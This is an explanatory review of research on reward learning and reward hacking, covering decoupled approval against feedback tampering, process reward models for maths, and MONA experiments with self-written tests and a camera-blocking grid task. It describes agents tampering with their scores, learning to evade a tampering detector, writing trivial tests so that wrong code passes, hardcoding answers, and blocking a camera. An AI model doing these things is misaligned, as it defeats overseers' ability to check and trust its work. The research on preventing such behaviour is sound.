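COACH also learned five behaviours on a wheeled robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The rater, one of the researchers, used teaching techniques that suit COACH. But one test showed a fault in TAMER itself. The rater taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving it a rapid burst of rewards. When the rater later gave it a single reward for staying, the robot drove off. One reward was less than the model had predicted, so the agent lowered its estimated reward for staying until it fell below the estimate for moving forward.

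### Mistaking advantage for reward

Raters who compare clips of behaviour may also be judging advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two clips in which an agent takes two steps, each with a reward of −1. The agent moves towards its goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, but most people would prefer the first, which has a total advantage of 0, to the second, which has a total advantage of −4. The standard method for learning from comparisons assumes that people judge total reward, but Knox and colleagues had earlier found that advantage fitted a set of human preferences better.

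If people do judge advantage, the resulting reward model contains advantages, which the agent treats as rewards. This would be harmless if the advantages were exact. No action would score above zero, so the agent could not gain reward by repeating a loop of actions, and it would do best by always taking the zero-scoring action, whatever the discount factor.

Comparisons reveal only differences in score. Adding 0.2 to the score of every step leaves every prediction about clips of equal length unchanged, but it can give a loop a positive score. If each step of a loop has a true advantage of −0.1, it now scores 0.1, and the total grows for as long as the agent keeps circling. An agent that picks the action with the highest score at each step makes the same choices as before.

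In 1,080 simulated runs on small grids, the two ways of using the learned scores led to different performance in 75. Knox and colleagues correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these, based on the task and the loop with the highest total score. If that total was above zero, the agent that added up scores avoided finishing. This hurt performance in tasks with a goal and helped in tasks where it was best to continue. If every loop had a negative total, the agent was too eager to finish. Adding zero-value steps after the end of the task to the comparisons brought the highest scores closer to zero but did not fully remove the error. The simulated raters were designed to judge advantage, so the runs show the effect of the mistake, not how often people judge this way.

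The same argument applies to chatbots, which developers commonly train one reply at a time even though a conversation has many turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but correct if they are advantages. The argument also suggests that if every decent reply scores above zero, training a chatbot on the total score for a conversation would reward it for prolonging the conversation.

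### When the agent can corrupt its feedback

A one-step horizon doesn't help if a single action can falsify its own score. Suppose an office robot can either work, which its overseer scores at 1, or press a button that adds 10 to the score the computer records. The overseer scores pressing the button at 0, but the computer records 10, so training favours pressing it.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed that the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training adjusts the likelihood of only the action the overseer was asked about. The overseer could get a similar result by scoring every action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait each time.

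To see why this works, write d(a′) for the overseer's honest score and b(a) for the amount that the executed action adds to the record. Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, multiplies the recorded score by ∇ log π(a′), the direction in which to change the agent's settings to make a′ more likely. Each update is therefore proportional to

[d(a′) + b(a)] × ∇ log π(a′)

Because the two draws are independent, the average of the part containing b(a) splits into a product:

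average of b(a) × average of ∇ log π(a′)

The second average is zero. Weighting each ∇ log π(a′) by the probability π(a′) gives ∇π(a′), and these sum to the gradient of the total probability, which is 0 because the total is always 1. So, on average, only the honest score affects training.

If the agent asks about the action it carries out, a and a′ are the same, so the average of the product no longer factors into two separate averages. The average of b(a) × ∇ log π(a) is then the gradient of the average corruption. This gradient is generally not zero, and following it makes the agent corrupt its score more.

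Suppose the office robot currently works half the time and presses the button half the time, and a single setting controls the balance. The direction is then +0.5 for pressing and −0.5 for working.

| Carried out | Asked about | Recorded score | Push towards pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Press | 0 + 10 = 10 | +5 |
| Press | Work | 1 + 10 = 11 | −5.5 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |

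With independent draws, all four rows are equally likely and the average push is −0.25, the same as without the button. If the robot always asks about what it did, only the top and bottom rows occur, and the average is +2.25 towards pressing. In a test by Uesato and colleagues with the same scores, the agent strongly favoured the right action in 95 of 100 runs with decoupled training and in none with ordinary approval training. The false 10 still makes single updates vary widely, so the agent may need many updates before the errors cancel.

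### Apples and movable blocks

The main experiment took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where feedback is a score represented by the distance between two blocks. An agent can change the score by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each, while a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The best plan was to collect the small apples first, then stand on a sensor that opened the door.

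A program acted as the overseer. The researchers first trained an agent whose rewards did not pass through the blocks, then used that agent's estimates to score each possible action by the action's expected return minus the average for all actions. These approval scores accounted for later consequences but included no penalty for moving the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

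| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

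The largest drop in tampering, from 78 per cent to 26 or 18, came before any decoupling. Uesato and colleagues attribute it to the one-step horizon, because the approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to apples but didn't go looking for them. But these agents also had better guidance, from a trained program that rated each action, so the horizon may not explain the whole drop. The effect of decoupling is easier to isolate because the paired agents were otherwise nearly identical. Decoupling cut tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two-thirds with policy gradients, down to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

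Patching the reward with the detector can teach an agent to evade detection. The detector missed no tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where the approving program had learned to rate tampering lower. All the approval agents tampered in 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, compared with 68 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who recognises tampering beforehand can evidently prevent much of it even without decoupling, at least when the blocks are easy to avoid.

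### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires the executed action to add the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. For example, an assistant might send its overseer a message arguing that such messages are valuable, which would raise the score only when the assistant asks about sending one. The equivalent in the office example is a button that adds 10 to the score only when the robot asks about pressing it. The push in the second row of the table is then −0.5 instead of −5.5, and the average becomes +1 towards pressing.

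Even then, decoupling helps somewhat if the bad action starts out rare, because the robot must happen to draw it twice in the same step for training to reinforce it. With these figures, training discourages the button as long as the robot presses it less than 10 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary approval training encourages it however rare it is. Uesato and colleagues suspected that something like this explains why their method worked in REALab, where the assumption does not strictly hold.

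The proof also assumes accurate approval, which decoupling makes harder to achieve. The overseer has to score an action that the agent may never have taken. If the agent didn't take it, hindsight feedback is impossible, and the overseer must imagine the result or get a forecast of it, for example by having a frozen model play the action out. In the experiment, a program that already knew the task gave these answers over roughly 100 million steps. No person could answer that many questions, and the people who trained Tetris agents had mostly stopped after five games.

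## Grading mathematical solutions line by line

A written solution to a mathematics problem is even better suited to step-by-step rating than Tetris is. The rater can see every line, take as long as necessary and often consult an answer key. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each line.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a solution that outcome and process supervision grade differently. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A language model began correctly, with 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12. Outcome supervision gives the solution full marks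 because 12 is right, while process supervision accepts the first line and rejects the second.

An invalid step that happens to give the right answer may fail on the next problem. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Training on final answers reinforces the trick whenever it works.

Process supervision resembles approving single actions, with each line of the solution as an action. But graders usually judge whether a line is correct, not whether it was worth writing, and a correct line may not help solve the problem.

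### Right answers from bad reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered incorrectly. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with correct final answers in which human annotators found at least one wrong line.

One version of the model learned from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones that reached the correct answer, then repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

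At test time, each version again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict, after each line, whether the final answer will be right. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, learns to predict whether the lines so far are correct. To train the step-level model, the researchers had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions.

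| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome-supervised reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
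| Imitation, then step-level reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitation did, without needing worked solutions, but more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. The exact figures are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The reasoning error rates in the top two rows are 7.9 and 4.8 per cent if both annotators had to see an error for it to count, and 31.7 and 18.0 per cent if one was enough. The models also differed in more than how they were scored, since one imitated people and the other learned from its own attempts.

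The outcome-supervised reward model did surprisingly well at reducing reasoning errors. It was trained only on final-answer labels, yet it agreed with those labels 77 per cent of the time and with human labels of single lines 85 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound line more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this result may not hold outside mathematics. A wrong line in a calculation seldom leads to the right answer, but manipulating users may well raise their reported satisfaction.

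The model in the last row trained with a one-step horizon. It wrote 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there. The short horizon barely reduced accuracy, perhaps because the labels already partly reflected a line's effect on later steps. Annotators had instructions to count a line as a major mistake if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution, even if the line was true.

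### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues ran a larger comparison at OpenAI, published as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023). They used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and built their main reward models from GPT-4. People labelled each line positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for lines that were subtly misleading or valid but unhelpful. The training data contain 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

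The researchers favoured labelling solutions that the current step-level reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be wrong about at least one line in each. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. In a smaller simulation, the researchers estimated that choosing solutions by a similar method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

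For the test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. A reward model picked one solution per problem, and a program checked its final answer. The step-level reward model, which ranked solutions by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each line was correct, picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems. The outcome-supervised reward model did so for 72.4 per cent, and a majority vote for 69.6 per cent.

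The two reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes them harder to compare. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many, but the researchers had not selected them for looking right while being wrong. They therefore used the large step-level reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. Training on step labels still gave better results at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large reward model also worked better than checking final answers, because the large model could mark down a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

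The 78.2 per cent measures how well a reward model can choose among solutions from a model that was not trained on the reward model's scores. Training on those scores is a harder test, because the model writing the solutions adapts to them.

Both benchmarks are now of little use for comparing methods, because models solve nearly all the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model solved 97.3 per cent of the same 500 problems, now known as MATH-500, with a single attempt at each. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model from Alibaba's Qwen team reached 96.7 per cent on GSM8K by majority vote among eight solutions. But when the Qwen researchers checked that model's solutions with correct answers by hand, they found wrong lines in many of them, especially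 on harder questions.

### Where the step labels come from

Human step labels are expensive because the labeller has to understand the mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labeller with a language model that completes the solution from a given line several times. If c of N completions reach the known right answer, the line gets one of these labels:

soft label = c / N

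hard label = 1 if c is at least 1, otherwise 0

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per line. The score comes from outcomes, not from anyone's judgement of the line, which raises a safety concern when the steps are actions in the world. The soft label estimates Q, the expected return after an action if the completing model takes over from there.

The label therefore depends on how good the completing model is. Suppose a line is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 20 per cent of completions succeed. All eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent, in which case the correct line gets a hard label of 0. Now suppose a line is wrong, but 10 per cent of completions recover from the mistake. At least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent, so the wrong line gets a hard label of 1 more often than not.

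Even such noisy labels can help. When Wang and colleagues used them to train a model, its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6 to 33.0 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent when they used an outcome-supervised reward model instead.

Zhang and colleagues compared completion labels with direct judgements by a larger language model and with the human labels from Lightman and colleagues. They trained a step-level reward model on each set of labels and gave each model two tests. In the first, the model picked the best of eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong line in a solution or conclude that there was none. The ProcessBench score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and is zero for a model that calls every solution correct.

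| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answer from best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human judgement | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels were best for finding errors but worst for picking answers. The differences in picking answers were small, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of right answers reached through faulty reasoning. A reward model that marks these down can score lower on a test that checks only answers.

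The completion-trained reward model also rejected many correct solutions to hard problems. It accepted 91 per cent of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 54 per cent on the hardest set, while the model trained on human labels accepted 95 and 86 per cent. One would expect this if completions often fail on hard problems even when they continue from a correct line.

To reduce the noise, the Qwen team kept only the solutions where the completions and the judging model agreed on where the error was. About 40 per cent remained, and training on them worked about as well as training on all of the judging model's labels. With more data, the same method produced a reward model of similar size that scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that the researchers asked to find the error, scored 87.9.

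### Adding up the scores

To rank solutions by their step scores, a developer has to combine the scores. Adding them favors longer solutions, much as adding up praise rewarded the maze robot for walking in circles. A solution with twelve mediocre steps scored 0.6 each totals 7.2 and outranks one with three good steps scored 0.95 each, which totals 2.85.

| Way of combining | Twelve steps at 0.6 | Three steps at 0.95 | Twelve steps at 0.98 |
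|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.2 | 2.85 | 11.76 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Taking the minimum reverses the order of the first two solutions. Multiplying does too, but it also ranks the three-step solution above the one with twelve excellent steps. The best choice depends partly on what the scores mean. A score based on completions already predicts how the whole solution will end, so multiplying such scores counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for completion-trained reward models, while the product or minimum suited those trained on direct judgements.

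*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared using the sum of the step scores in training with using the minimum. The step-level reward model gave positive scores to introductory lines about how to approach a problem and negative scores to wrong lines in the solution. With the sum, the model being trained learned to write the introduction and leave out the solution. Training collapsed at the 25th update. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by the 80th update.

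With the minimum, every line up to and including the worst one gets the worst line's score as its return, and later lines get 0. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 produce returns of 0.2, 0.2 and 0, whereas adding up the scores from each line onwards produces 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by replacing each score r with

r* = r × e^(−r/T) / (the sum of e^(−r/T) over all lines)

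and adding up the results as usual. At their setting of T = 0.1, the line that scored 0.2 gets 99.7 per cent of the weight.

This kept training stable for more than 200 updates. The best version averaged about 49 per cent on the benchmarks, close to the 48 per cent from training on checked final answers, and training on step scores took about 30 per cent as many updates to reach a given accuracy. But at around the 270th update, the model started answering problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model gave these responses high scores because it scores each line without information about whether anything follows. Using the minimum score does not prevent this, because a response that attempts nothing difficult has no bad line to lower its score. Similar reward hacking appeared in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

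Checking the final answers to a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3 per cent, though most of the gain came from a single benchmark. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in another run, training collapsed even with the checks. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Scoring these solutions 0 did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

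### Why DeepSeek left step scores out

*DeepSeek-R1* lists step-level reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Models might not label steps well enough, and human labeling would not scale. DeepSeek also concluded that a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it would take extra computing and complicate the process.

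Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the point about reward hacking, at least for training on step scores alone. They also show why the definition of a step matters. In one variant, a flaw in how the researchers calculated advantages penalised solutions with more steps, so the model learned to put everything into one enormous step, which left no separate steps to grade.

DeepSeek still considered step scores useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. For training, it relied on checks of final answers, which are harder to exploit but leave the reasoning ungraded. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise warns against using learned step scores as the main training signal.

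### Steps taken with tools

A tool-using agent's steps are harder to grade than the lines of a mathematical solution. A coding agent that opens a file that turns out to be irrelevant may have made a mistake or may have been exploring sensibly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers therefore have to use eventual outcomes to estimate whether an action was correct, which brings back the problems of completion labels.

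People can also label agents' steps directly. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 language models against such labels and found that the models tended to label steps as good and had trouble recognising neutral ones. Adding their step scores to outcome scores still helped to pick better attempts. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether reward models could choose a correct action over a plausible wrong one. Performance varied considerably, and reward models specialised in tool use showed promise.

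Step scores can also be nearly useless for predicting success. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) applied them to coding agents and reported an average step reward of 0.4894 on tasks the agents solved and 0.4818 on tasks they failed. The scores encouraged efficient work but could also favour changes that made sense individually and left the task unfinished.

Training an agent to maximise its step scores can make those scores even less informative. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step reward kept rising during training while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers trained several reward models on different parts of the data, in case one revealed errors in the others, but the scores from all of them kept rising.

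*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) applies step scores to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system scores the steps after the attempt ends, and training uses those scores to adjust how much credit each step receives. The scoring can therefore use hindsight, unlike approval given before an action. One of the benchmarks covers 177 applications and includes human labels for every step and a verdict on each whole attempt, so researchers can check both kinds of judgement on the same work.

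### Marking whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the grader has to judge the argument itself. The grader can read every line but give the whole proof a single mark, which avoids having to define a step. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model trained to prove hard theorems, compares five sets of instructions for a grading model. Under the strict version, the grading model gives a mark from 0 to 7 using a scheme written for the problem, but allows proofs that use a different order or technique from the reference solution.

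DeepSeek also graded whole proofs. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to find faults in proofs and rewarded the proof-writing model for fixing faults before submitting its work. The verifier sometimes reported faults that did not exist, so DeepSeek added a second check of its criticisms. DeepSeek alternated between improving the verifier and the proof-writing model, and used more compute to check the hardest proofs so that it could label them without human help.

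Reliability is still a problem for such graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected expert marks for attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and built a system that generates deceptive proofs by repeatedly criticising its own work. Their new grading method improved agreement with the expert marks by 26.4 per cent over the previous best grader, on a measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily, but it reduced grading error by only 14 per cent.

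## A coding agent that writes its own tests

A developer who cannot easily check an AI's code might ask the AI to write tests first and then a program that passes them. The tests turn a vague request into something a computer can check. But an agent that writes its own tests can raise its score by making them easy. Farquhar and colleagues used this problem to try out MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training reinforces the step using only that score. The idea came partly from Christiano's approval-directed agent.

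### What each kind of training rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to maximise the expected return from there on (rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …). MONA aims to maximise only

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward for the action, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. For example, an agent that proposes a good design for a program hasn't produced working code yet, so r_I is 0 and all its reward comes from r_A. In practice, one score can cover both.

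The overseer can take as long as they need to decide r_A. They can also ask the agent to explain its action, although an explanation gives the agent another way to mislead them. The overseer should not use the actual result of the action, because if good results raised approval, the agent could again gain by setting up results that only look good.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper is about which future events the agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each variable to the ones it affects. The agent has an incentive to control a variable if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that variable, to a reward that training aims to maximise. Let sᵢ be the state that the action at step i produces, and let T be the last step.

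| Training | States the agent has an incentive to control | Rewards the agent has an incentive to control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | sᵢ and all later states up to s_T | rᵢ and all later rewards up to r_T |
| MONA | sᵢ | r_I and r_A for step i |

Under ordinary training, the action affects sᵢ, which affects sᵢ₊₁, and so on to the end of the episode. Each of these states affects a reward the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, the action still affects the later states, but those states don't affect r_I or r_A for the current step, so the agent gains nothing by controlling them.

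Approval itself remains on the list, so the agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also doesn't rule out that the steps that look best to the overseer one at a time could, by chance, add up to a reward hack.

### Two steps and two scores

The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, had to solve simple programming problems written in English. In the first step it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. In the second step it received the problem again, along with its tests, and wrote the program.

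| Step | Main score | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Average rating of the tests, from 0 to 1 | Small deductions for the wrong number or format; the total counts a tenth as much as the program's score |
| Program | Share of the agent's own tests that the program passes, from 0 to 1 | Minus 0.002 for each character |

A second, unchanging copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the tests. A test earned 1 if its input was valid and its answer correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The rater's instructions did not mention coverage, so in principle ten copies of one correct test would score as well as ten varied ones. This setup imitates an overseer who can spot a wrong test but cannot tell what is missing from a set of correct ones.

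The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much. The researchers therefore told it that it was a "bad programmer" and asked for an incorrect solution, so that training had errors to correct. They believe this prompt affected learning in subtle ways, and no one would build a real coding agent this way.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same 649 problems and the same scores, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds. The methods differed only in their horizon, with ordinary training also crediting the tests with the score of the program that followed. The researchers measured true performance by running the programs on reliable tests that the agent had not written.

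### What the agents learned

Both agents became better programmers over the first 300 to 400 training steps, but their tests were already starting to differ. In one problem, they had to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested phrases, single letters and a string of spaces.

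By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program, `return A`, returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent solved the problem with Python's built-in sorting function, `sorted(A)`. Later, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned the same answer for every input.

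This happens because the scoring rules let a wrong program score higher than the right one when the tests are weak enough. Both `return A` and `return sorted(A)` pass the trivial tests, but `return A` is eight characters shorter, so its length penalty is 0.016 smaller.

Harsher ratings for the tests would hardly have helped. If the rater had given a set of weak tests 0 instead of 1, the agent would have lost 0.1 overall, but it would have gained 0.5 by passing all ten tests instead of five. MONA never weighs the rating against the number of tests passed, because it compares a set of tests only with other sets of tests.

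The ordinary agent got a higher measured score than MONA, but its programs did worse on the held-out tests. MONA's lower score was expected because MONA does not maximise the total. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The ordinary agent also received a separate score for each step, as in process supervision, so scoring the steps did not prevent the hack while training still added up the scores.

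### Why MONA's tests were not trivial

MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer easy tests, but it also gives no reason to avoid them if the rater checks only validity and correctness. Filan (2025) raised this point in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with Lindner, who helped develop MONA, and noted that trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write.

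Lindner answered that the model did not start out with a habit of writing trivial tests, and that one-step training would not have pushed it towards one. He also suspected that the rater slightly favoured fuller sets of tests, despite its instructions, and thought this was probably the main reason. The researchers had not tried a rater that judged correctness alone. Lindner considered the bias realistic, since a person would find ten copies of the same test odd even without suspecting a trick.

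Both methods used the same rater, so its bias cannot explain why one agent hacked and the other did not. But the experiment does not show how well MONA would do with an overseer without that bias. A rater that judged only correctness might even favour easy tests a little, because a model is less likely to get their answers wrong. In the capitalisation problem, both agents made mistakes in their expected answers. The ordinary agent, for example, gave "Pandas" where the right answer was "PandaS".

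### Cheating within one step

Even with good tests, the agent could cheat in the second step by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. This is single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not address, and it happened in some runs. Lindner said it was more common under ordinary training but did not know why.

The length penalty removed the incentive for this kind of cheating, which was the kind the researchers had noticed. Ten special cases of 40 characters each would reduce the reward by 0.8, which is most of what a program can get for passing its tests. However, the penalty probably strengthened the incentive to use the multi-step hack, since it gave `return A` a higher reward than a correct program.

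The single-step hack is also easier to spot. An overseer can see the special cases by reading the program, but will notice the problem with `return A` only by asking what the tests left out.

Lindner described ordinary RLHF as "kind of MONA already" because developers typically train a chatbot on one response at a time. This training doesn't reward the chatbot for setting up a hack for a later turn, but the chatbot can still learn single-step hacks such as flattery.

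Training on longer conversations does not remove such hacks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a chatbot on single replies in one experiment and on whole conversations with a simulated user in another, where the reward was the average score of the replies. The reward model was easy to game in both cases, and the chatbot learned some of the same tricks, including packing several questions into one reply.

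MONA differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in the kind of task. Lindner gave the example of an agent that does research for a day. In ordinary training, the agent would be scored on its final result, while under MONA it might work for an hour and then be judged on whether its approach was good. A developer can lengthen MONA's horizon to several steps, which gives a range of methods between RLHF and ordinary agent training.

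### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler task, Camera Dropbox, to study longer horizons. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid and pushes two boxes towards a hole in one corner. The designer wants exactly one box in the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

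| Behaviour | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera and push in both boxes | 2 | 0 |

The agent also loses 0.01 for each move. This is too little to deter the hack, because an episode lasts at most 50 moves and the reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers calculated the best policy for pushing in a single box. An action's approval was the reward this policy would collect from the resulting position. Blocking the camera only wastes moves by this standard, because a policy that stops at one box cannot benefit from it. The simulated overseer therefore discourages the hack without recognising it.

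With perfect approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. It began to block the camera when the horizon was long enough to include both the blocking and the reward for the second box. This happened first from positions where the hack took few moves and, as the horizon grew, eventually from nearly all starting positions.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval scores. Moving one step closer to finishing changes perfect approval by only 0.01, while the largest errors had a standard deviation of 0.9. With approval this noisy, an agent with a one-step horizon often failed to push in any box. A longer horizon helped because the agent could find the reward for the first box without relying on the overseer.

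The agent still did the task properly without hacking at a range of horizons, which Lindner recalls as roughly 5 to 15 steps. The upper end depends on how many steps the hack takes to produce a reward, which errors in the approval barely affect. The lower end rises as approval gets worse, because the agent has to look further ahead to make up for bad advice.

Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered, but he also pointed out that random errors are a mild test because they rarely reward every move of a hack. An overseer who consistently favors a move that also sets up a hack would be more dangerous. Random errors still did some harm, since agents with very noisy approval avoided the hack less well than agents with no approval, though the agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to do the task.

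In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the researchers varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera, from one to three. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started hacking. The safe horizon therefore depends on the hack, so a developer who doesn't know what hacks exist cannot calculate it and has to guess cautiously.

### A longer horizon is not always better

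Extending the horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but Farquhar and colleagues constructed an exception. An agent chooses between two paths, each with three rewards. In Lindner's version, the rewards are 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one.

| Horizon | Upper path | Lower path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | −1 | Upper |
| Two steps | −9 | 9 | Lower |
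| Three steps | 91 | −91 | Upper |

The one-step agent makes the right choice by luck, while the two-step agent looks further ahead and gets it wrong. A one-step agent can also stumble on a reward hack this way, if the hack's first step happens to look good for an unrelated reason. The researchers therefore could not prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less likely, and less dangerous, than learning one through training that rewards the whole sequence.

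### From perfect approval to learned approval

In the experiments so far, a program calculated the best policy for each horizon exactly. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the same task, which is closer to how developers train real agents. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final figures from their released data and then tried an overseer that had learned from examples.

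| Agent | Training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | About 1,000,000 | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 1,536 | 0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the MONA agent in the second row avoided the hack only because it never discovered it. They started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. That agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch.

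Heath's learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to the hack. Approval was the first probability minus the second.

The result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full episodes of up to 50 moves each. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 it would get by wandering around until time ran out. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little opportunity to push in two. Heath acknowledges this and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak for the agent to learn anything from them, good or bad. Most settings also had only one run. A fairer comparison would train the agent with perfect approval for 1,536 steps too, or the learned-approval agent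 for a million.

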